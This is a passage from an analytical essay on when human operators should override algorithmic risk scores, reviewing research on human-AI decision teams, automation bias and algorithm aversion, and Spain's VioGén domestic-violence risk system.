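The average result is similar in experiments outside the courts. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and analysed 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results below are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

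| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where the AI was the better one | −0.54 |
| People alone, where the people were the better ones | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference on average.

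When an agency's model predicts more accurately than its staff, giving staff the final decision will tend to lower accuracy, although they will still do better than they did without a score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study of risk prediction in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm.

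Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble real use. The difference matters here because a participant can learn about a hotel review only from the text on the screen, while a doctor or police officer can ask a question, make a phone call or look at the person.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. Adjusting the formula's weights would not have helped, because broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula may not contain one.

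Overrides based on a decisive fact missing from the record can be valuable even when overrides as a whole do harm. In an invented example, a hospital makes 10,000 decisions about whether to admit patients or have them wait, and operators override the score in 1,050 of them. In 50 of these overrides, the operators have learned such a fact, and they are right 48 times. In the other 1,000, they go by a general impression and are right 400 times.

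| Policy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net change in errors, against the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all overrides | 448 | 602 | 154 more |
| Ban all overrides | 0 | 0 | None |
| Allow only the 50 | 48 | 2 | 46 fewer |

On average, overrides here made decisions worse. Banning them all would prevent 154 errors but give up the chance to prevent another 46.

Getting operators to stop at 50 is the hard part. Almost any fact can look like a broken leg to someone who already disagrees with the score, and an out-of-state address apparently looked like one to some of the judges. A real broken leg is a checkable fact that is missing from the record or wrong in it and has an obvious bearing on the outcome, and a second person could confirm each of these features. QCovid replaced a missing body mass index with 31, so a doctor who had just weighed a slim patient knew that one input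 was wrong.

Operators can sometimes recognise a bad score without knowing what caused it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. This counts against banning overrides, since the staff caught some of the computer's errors. It also suggests that requiring approval doesn't stop people from making justified overrides.

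The city in the bail study had a similar arrangement. Officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval, and could note aggravating factors that the score didn't use. These notes appeared in about 10 percent of cases and helped predict misconduct, but the weaker judges, who relied too much on their own impressions, gave them too little weight.

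### When the score predicts only part of what matters

Accuracy is a fair test of bail judges because the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that people making sentencing and college admissions decisions may have several aims. Lee and colleagues describe research finding that Virginia judges who received risk scores at sentencing were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Those decisions may have been poor predictions of reoffending, but a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence for reasons unrelated to that risk.

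Rationing help also has more than one aim. A patient's very high risk score may be accurate, but admitting her to intensive care would still be wrong if she has refused it. Another patient may be too ill to benefit. Counting these departures from the score as errors because the patient later died would judge the operator on predicting death, when the operator's task was to decide whom to admit.

However, this objection can justify too much. If every clinician adds a private preference for parents or against smokers, patients face a different policy on each shift. When an aim applies to many cases, such as giving weight to lifetime gain in the liver scheme, the agency would do better to change the formula or the written rule. That leaves the operator a smaller set of cases, in which following the score would defeat an aim the agency already accepts.

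### Like cases

Without a common rule, the treatment a person receives can depend heavily on which staff member handles the case. *Simple rules for complex decisions* found that some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants and others just 50 percent. Young defendants who had missed court four or more times were released about as often as older ones who had missed it once. Staff can also use their discretion differently by race. Lee and colleagues describe a Kentucky reform in which risk scores set a recommended default, and judges overrode it with harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. But they also cite research from Allegheny County, where the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which call screeners took up cases of Black and white children, and the screeners' judgement narrowed it to 9 percent.

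Two people with identical records may still differ in some way that matters, and if they do, a formula that treats them the same violates the principle in premise 3. An equally good formula might also have ranked people differently. Lee and colleagues built two models for a selective US university, using the same inputs and slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but more than 70 percent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other.

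The university's admissions officers then reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Applicants with the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, so the officers were evidently using the score as one consideration among many. If the university had treated the score as final, everyone would have faced the same rule, which has some value, but some applicants near the threshold would have lost their place because of a developer's arbitrary choice of which years of data to use.

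### When deliberation costs lives

A pause to check a score delays help for everyone, including the people whose scores were right. It is worth making when

chance that the check corrects a mistake × benefit of the correction > harm from the delay

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher takes a minute to check each score. The delay lowers every patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, while correcting a mistake raises that patient's chance by 60. The check then saves more lives than it loses only if it corrects a mistake in more than one call in 12. If it corrects one in only one call in 100, the delay will kill about eight people for each one the check saves. These numbers are invented, but there is a serious case for acting on the score first and reviewing it afterwards when a few minutes can affect whether someone survives.

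This argument applies to fewer systems than the word "emergency" suggests. REACH VET produces its list once a month, and a transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer, so staff can make a phone call without anyone dying from the delay. Some overrides also need no deliberation. If the software reports a cardiac arrest and the dispatcher then hears the patient talking, the dispatcher can change course at once. The inequality is a much stronger reason against routine second thoughts than against acting on a decisive fact the operator already has.

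### The claimed right to a human decision

The argument so far has been about whether the operator's discretion improves results. Some people think that a person affected by an important decision is entitled to have a human make it, regardless of the effect on accuracy. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version of this right. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing".

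Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no justification for such a right. Where people and machines can do the same task, he argues, machines often make fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. A wish to take part in the decision doesn't require a human judge, and people may find it more degrading to have a powerful stranger rank them in a hurry than to get a result from a computer. Officials often act without giving reasons, while a model's designers settle their reasons in advance. A human may also rely on crude generalisations where a model uses detailed facts about the individual. Huq sees a possible problem in using statistics about a group to blame someone for a past act, but predicting who needs help involves no blame.

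Insisting on human judgement also has drawbacks. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes. The officials who took over found defective ones at a far lower rate. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Cary Coglianese, another law professor, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and expects that people may one day claim a right to machine decisions where machines decide better.

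Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, replies that individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and that only human judgement can do this. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that they doubt algorithms can handle. Both points have some force in a criminal trial but less in triage, which consists of comparing people. A doctor with one bed and two patients can't assess either purely on their own merits.

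Huq's remedy of improving the model comes too late for people who need help now. He opens with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official looked into it and found the error. A better background check would have helped the next applicant, but Taylor needed somebody who could act on the correct facts that week. Recalibrating a model months later would likewise not help a patient who needs a bed tonight.

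In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) accepts much of the criticism and concludes that the right has failed at everything its supporters wanted from it, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes involving people before, after and above the individual decision as well. That seems right, though Taylor's case supports only giving somebody the power to correct a decision when the facts behind it are wrong, which is narrower than a right to have a human weigh everything afresh.

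### Which overrides to keep

A total ban on overrides can't meet that claim, and the evidence doesn't support one. It would lose the gains from the best judges and from the Allegheny staff who distrusted faulty scores. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two sensible reasons to allow overrides: errors in the data and unusual facts that make the score unreliable.

The evidence supports a strict limit on overriding the score. An operator should follow it unless she can state a checkable fact that is missing from the record or wrong in it, and that changes either the likely outcome or what the help would achieve. Feeling that the patient's age should have counted for more isn't enough, because the formula already weighs age and probably does so better than she would.

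Angelova and colleagues conclude instead that the right amount of discretion depends on who is using it. A court could in principle identify its best judges and let them override the score freely, because roughly one released defendant in six commits misconduct and each judge soon has many outcomes on record. A police force trying to prevent killings can't do this. At the 0.03 percent base rate in the earlier invented case, an officer who handled 1,000 reports would expect to see 0.3 deaths, so the force would learn almost nothing about her skill from outcomes, even over a long career. It has to assess the reason she gives for each override instead.

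The limit on overriding the score can be looser where helping more people costs little, as with England's shielding list. When the number of beds is fixed, moving one patient up the list moves another down, and the doctor who makes the change has often never met that other patient.

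## Automation bias and what experiments show

An operator who may override a risk score only for a checkable fact must look for that fact, and critics of these scores worry that operators will stop looking. Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of looking for evidence oneself. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who define it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

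Automation bias can cause omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a police officer taking a woman's report might not ask whether her violent ex-partner owns a gun because the software gave her a low risk score. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, if the software gives another woman a high score because it has confused two men with the same name, an officer might send her the only free patrol car even though he has the right man's clean record open in front of him.

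A case the model misses is an omission error only if an officer would have discovered the danger without the score. This condition applies to each of the six people the model missed in the earlier invented police example. Showing that it holds requires a comparison with people who do the same work without the score. A high acceptance rate, like the one reported for Spain's VioGén, isn't enough evidence by itself, because operators may have good reasons to agree with a score.

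How much weight a score deserves depends on what else the operator knows. Suppose a score answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and an officer's impression is right 70 percent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When the two disagree, the chance that the score is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79 percent

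She should follow the score, even though it will be wrong in about one in five such disagreements. But if she has a fact that points to the right answer 99 percent of the time, the same calculation gives the score only an 8 percent chance of being right, and following it would be automation bias.

Several other things can make an operator agree with a score, and from outside they look much the same.

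| Behaviour | What the operator does | How it differs from automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checks less than she should because the system usually works | It concerns how much she checks; she can check everything and still give the score too much weight |
| Anchoring | Starts from the first number she sees and adjusts too little | It would happen just as much if a colleague had supplied the number |
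| Obedience | Follows the score because a superior told her to | She may privately think the score is wrong |
| Fear of blame | Follows a score she doubts because an override could hurt her career | She would override if nobody could trace the decision to her |
| Justified reliance | Follows the score because it is better than her other evidence | Following it reduces errors overall, though some outputs are wrong |

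An agency that mistakes one of these for another will probably choose the wrong remedy. Training an officer to spot bad scores won't help much if she already spots them but is afraid to say so.

### How a score crowds out other evidence

A triage nurse who sees a patient's low risk score before speaking to him may ask fewer questions because she already has an answer. If he mentions that he fainted that morning, she may put it down to nerves. Even if she begins to doubt the score, she can accept it with one click, while overriding it may require a written justification and even a call to a supervisor.

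Experiments support parts of this account. Some people who follow a wrong output haven't finished checking it against other information. Others find contradictory information but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that weren't there. An operator's sincere report that she checked an output is therefore weak evidence that she did.

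Overriding a score is also riskier for an operator than agreeing with it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Overriding a score is a visible action, but an operator who follows a score that proves wrong can share the blame with the software. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes how readily people shift responsibility onto automated systems.

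According to *Computer Says No*, people examine a decision more thoroughly and use more information when they feel accountable for it. But imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues. The pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

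### When the aid is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which people did a simulated flight task either with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The students without the computer did better.

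Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, compares performance on identical events with and without an automated aid. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked. When it failed to flag events, people missed ones they would probably have caught without it. The report concludes that these omissions arose from having the aid, so general complacency doesn't explain them.

An aid can help on most occasions and still do harm overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that it raises the share of problems people catch by two percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 points when it fails. It will do more harm than good if it fails in more than about one event in 21. This example fits the conclusion of *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). Most of the research they examined found that clinicians performed better overall with decision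 support, but people often failed to recognise the new errors the support could introduce.

A later experiment with radiologists produced much larger effects. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

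| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how well the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. But it is hard to believe that very experienced radiologists would normally misread half their mammograms.

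A correct score can also distort a decision. Lee and colleagues describe laboratory research on government decisions in which Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, which may undermine a policy's aims even when people's predictions improve. In an intensive-care unit, a doctor who sees a precise probability of death might neglect the question of who would benefit from a bed, because the screen shows no number for it.

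### Selective adherence

People may also follow automated advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns, which researchers call selective adherence. This can produce unequal treatment even if the model makes the same errors for every group. Suppose a model wrongly scores 100 endangered women from each of two ethnic groups as low risk. Officers catch 40 of the errors in the first group but 20 in the second, because they believe that women in the second group exaggerate. That leaves 60 women unprotected in the first group and 80 in the second, and an audit of the model alone would not detect the difference.

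In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found no evidence that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving equivalent advice. In one experiment, members of the public did show the second bias, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the last experiment did not. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the civil servants' result might not last or apply in another country.

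Court data also suggest that people resist some errors more than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change racial disparities in which calls staff investigated. For the calls the model rated most dangerous, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children.

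### The Allegheny fault

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* mainly studies what happened when Allegheny County's tool went wrong. From August 2016, staff who screened calls about possible child abuse or neglect saw a score from 1 to 20. Two models produced it, one predicting whether the child would be removed from home and the other whether there would be another call. A removal score of 18 or more put the family in a "mandatory" category, which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

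The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, which left parts of some families' histories out of the calculation. The displayed score was usually close to the intended one, but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the intended scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

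Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but the rate for calls that met the mandatory criterion rose from 58 to 71 percent. They also noticed many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that score range. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a call that should have been mandatory as one that was correctly labeled.

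Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those given the label by mistake. Many of the mislabelled families probably should have scored just below 18, so investigating them may have been reasonable. But below the top band, staff treated families with overstated scores much like families whose displayed scores were correct, which is consistent with following the wrong number. The study is therefore much better evidence that operators can avoid omission errors than that they can avoid commission errors.

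Staff were also well placed to catch wrong scores. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, they heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the missing history was still visible. If the original record had been wrong, staff might have had nothing to contradict the score. The study relied on an accident because deliberately showing wrong scores to people who handle child-abuse reports would be unethical.

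### The Copenhagen alerts

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen had the opposite problem, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the phone and tell the caller to begin chest compressions. Copenhagen's ambulance service had a model that analysed live calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest.

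Between September 2018 and December 2019, whenever the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Under the protocol, dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician immediately, but they could ignore it. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the model detected.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of cardiac arrests with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5 percent without it (304 of 336). The difference wasn't statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the model had detected the arrests about 20 seconds sooner. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen.

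The alerts may still have helped. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised so many arrests that there were only 9.5 points left to gain. A trial of this size could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three points.

Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, because 82 percent of those assigned to the alert group were false alarms. Across all calls the model analysed, it detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5 percent, but dispatchers were right far more often when they suspected one. If they had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by only 2.7 percent. A service with spare ambulances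 might well accept this increase, but if a service was already short of them, other patients would wait longer.

Under-reliance on automation can also be deadly outside medicine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

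Judges' reliance on risk scores can fade over the years. Megan Stevenson found that after Kentucky introduced its risk tool for bail, judges' decisions shifted and then drifted back towards their old habits. Lee and colleagues describe a similar decline in Virginia, where risk scores influenced felony sentences but judges used them less over time. They also cite a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk score, in which showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. These findings show that officials do not automatically defer to a computer's output, though they do not show that the judges were right to ignore the scores.

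### Trials since 2025

The Copenhagen result came from a model built before 2019. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in Sweden that came closer to triage in the strict sense. The trial examined 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients needed it. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the patient's vital signs, usually measured later by the ambulance crew, were the worst or tied for the worst.

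| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7 percent |
| Dispatchers without the score | 62.5 percent |
| Dispatchers with the score | 68.3 percent |
| Always following the score (estimated) | 72.2 percent |

Dispatchers who saw the score followed it 80.9 percent of the time. Those who didn't see it chose the same patient 54.0 percent of the time, so the score changed many decisions. Overrides did more harm than good on average, with a net loss of about one correct choice for every five overrides.

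The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low, but this barely affected how often dispatchers followed its recommendations. They followed 81.7 percent of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3 percent of low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence ones were right 78.5 percent of the time and the low-confidence ones only 67.4 percent. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following the model when its confidence was high and leaving the other cases to dispatchers would have produced 71.8 percent correct choices, almost as many as following it every time. An agency could therefore let dispatchers decide the low-confidence cases with very little loss of accuracy.

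The main result is fragile. The trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 cases because one of the researchers needed to finish a doctoral thesis, and changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can determine whether the result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the randomisation when the computer withheld the score, which suggests that they wanted to see it. There is little else to compare the trial with. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a September 2026 review, found only one randomised trial among the five studies it classified as dispatch support.

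Military experiments have tested commission errors more directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify planes as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to answer, then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken part in a nine-country experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

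In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public switched to its answer. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and familiarity with AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain it, though they didn't test this. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who do that poorly alone have good reason to take advice, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been reasonable reliance on the AI.

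Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The number of rounds analysed is about what we would expect if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject. The researchers acknowledge that staying with an answer may reflect confidence in it more than distrust of the AI.

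Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Together with the Dutch experiments, this suggests that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. The cadets did switch more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent).

### What makes people rely too much or too little

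*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises earlier research that links over-reliance to complex tasks, time pressure and operators' lack of confidence in their own judgement. People rely less on a system after watching it repeat the same mistake, and are more willing to use one if they have some control over its output. Most studies that found automation bias involved diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while studies of algorithm aversion more often involved predicting what someone will do.

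The Copenhagen dispatchers don't fit this pattern. They had to diagnose cardiac arrest under severe time pressure, yet they made too little use of the alerts. The false alarms are a more likely explanation, because dispatchers learned from them that an alert was usually wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, people may instead rely on it too much, because they tend to become less vigilant when a system rarely fails.

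Experience can reduce automation bias, but not reliably. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* notes that familiarity with a system can also lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts. The effect of knowing about AI is also uncertain. In the nine-country experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those who knew a lot were less likely to. In the comparison with the cadets, knowledge of AI made no significant difference.

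Adding more people doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

The order of information probably also matters. The cadets had to give an answer before they saw any advice, so they had at least looked at the plane. An officer who sees a risk score first may never form an independent view. The West Point design also couldn't detect omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. This is a serious gap for police protection, where the main fear is that nobody questions a low score.

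### From the laboratory to life-and-death work

Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate automation bias in real work. A student in a flight simulator knows that nobody will die, so he may check less than a real pilot would. But he also has no career to protect and no other cases waiting, pressures that could make a real operator more reluctant to depart from a score. The Allegheny staff, who knew that a child might be in danger, corrected many low scores, but an exhausted dispatcher with no access to the underlying records might not do the same.

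The frequency of errors differs too. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and then 30 percent of the later ones were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often, and its staff would have time to learn to distrust it. A police officer may never get the chance to learn this, because killings are so rare.

Most of these experiments showed people a number, a label or a short recommendation. A generative model can instead write a fluent paragraph explaining why a patient can wait, which may affect operators differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that such language increases automation bias by sounding more confident than the output warrants, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

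The field studies also don't cover staff who have never worked without a score. The Allegheny screeners had learned to recognize dangerous calls before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova leave open whether people who started later would catch the same errors.

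## Spain's VioGén and the meaning of a 95 percent acceptance rate

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's national system for protecting women who report violence by a current or former partner. Police have used it since 2007, so many officers have probably never judged the danger from a violent partner without a computer's help. It combines a case file, which courts, prosecutors and prisons can also open, with a risk score that affects how much police protection a woman gets. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. Officers reportedly leave the score unchanged about 95 percent of the time. This acceptance rate doesn't prove that the police have handed the decision to the software, although critics often treat it as proof. There are better reasons to worry about VioGén.

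### From 35 questions to a risk level

When a woman reports her partner, an officer interviews her and fills in an online form. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version introduced in March 2019. It had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon, threatened suicide or shown extreme jealousy, and the officer marked each one as present or absent. Officers can also use witnesses, physical evidence and police databases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The software then calculates

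score = sum of the weights of all indicators marked present

VioGén gives more weight to indicators that studies have linked more closely to new violence. San Martín Segura (2023), in *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género*, describes the system as a fixed forecasting rule in digital form, since it doesn't learn from new cases. That makes it less opaque than many newer systems, but he adds that the limited public information about the model leaves doubts about how sound it is.

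Thresholds divide the scores into levels. Until 2025 there were five: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. In the version before 2019, a woman's level rose from low to medium at 21.9 points and from high to extreme at 45.3. The developers built and tested that version on 3,907 cases from autumn 2015, which they followed until the end of April 2016. They set the lowest threshold to miss few repeat attacks, and kept the number of cases at each level in proportion to the protection the police could supply. The evidence supports the claim that resources influenced the developers' choice of thresholds, but not Eticas's stronger conclusion that VioGén gives out only as many extreme scores as Spain can afford.

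Since 2019 a second calculation, called the H-scale, has estimated the risk of homicide. It can automatically raise a woman's risk level and mark her case as one "of special relevance" for judges and prosecutors. In the designers' study, it flagged 84 percent of the homicide cases and 40 percent of the others. Because these homicides are rare in Spain, nearly all its flags are false alarms. On 31 July 2026, 13,464 of 104,666 active cases had this mark, according to El Periódico Extremadura's *Más de 500 casos de violencia de género están en riesgo medio* (2026).

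The table below combines Eticas' re-assessment intervals with case counts from the end of January 2026, reported in El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026).

| Level | Next assessment | Typical police protection | Active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Within 60 days | Mainly follow-up calls | 87,937 |
| Medium | Within 30 days | Follow-up by a named officer | 14,566 |
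| High | Within 7 days | Patrols near her home, monitoring of the man's movements, sometimes an escort | 933 |
| Extreme | Within 72 hours | Police protection around the clock | 25 |

Police use a second form to re-assess a woman's risk, and they must do so immediately after a new incident. Her risk level can go up or down. Police can stop monitoring a low-risk case only in exceptional circumstances, after meeting the woman in person and assessing her again, and only if no court order or pending decision remains. They can also stop monitoring a low- or medium-risk case if the woman repeatedly and voluntarily gives up protection and no court order is in force.

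An officer who disagrees with the computed level can raise it but can't lower it. Officially, the officer makes the decision. The ministry's manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes an assessment as an estimate of probability that helps a professional decide, not as a prediction of the future.

### The score in court

The officer also sends the form and the score to the prosecutor and the judge. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* quotes María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, who says that a restraining order requires evidence of a crime and a serious danger to the victim. VioGén is one of several things she uses to assess the danger. She sometimes grants orders to women it rates at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger to a woman it rates at medium or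 high risk.

Other judges have relied on low scores. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state.

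In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, Itziar P., gave the police recordings of her husband's threats. The police rated the risk as low, and partly for that reason a judge refused to stop him seeing their two small daughters. He killed both girls seven months later. VioGén had estimated the risk of another attack on their mother. It hadn't been designed to assess the danger to the children, but the judge used its score that way. The 2019 form added a check for danger to children.

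Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that some Spanish courts are much more likely than others to grant restraining orders. Nobody knows how much the score contributes, he said, because researchers haven't systematically studied how courts or police use it.

### The deaths and the ministry's defence

From 2007 to 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, and 247 of them had previously received a VioGén score, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star republished. The other 743 had no police report on file, so VioGén could not have scored their risk.

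The Interior Ministry refused to disclose the risk levels of the 247. The Times found the levels of 98 victims in judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of them had been rated as negligible or low risk. The ministry's figures show that about 8 percent of the women VioGén rated as negligible risk, and 14 percent of those it rated as low, reported further harm.

One of the women VioGén scored as low risk was Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. The police accepted the score. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that Hemid had been tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours told the Times that the police hadn't interviewed them. The police also hadn't interviewed administrators at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. This was automation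 bias if the officers stopped investigating because of the low score, but if they had already finished their inquiries when they submitted the form, the failure came before the score.

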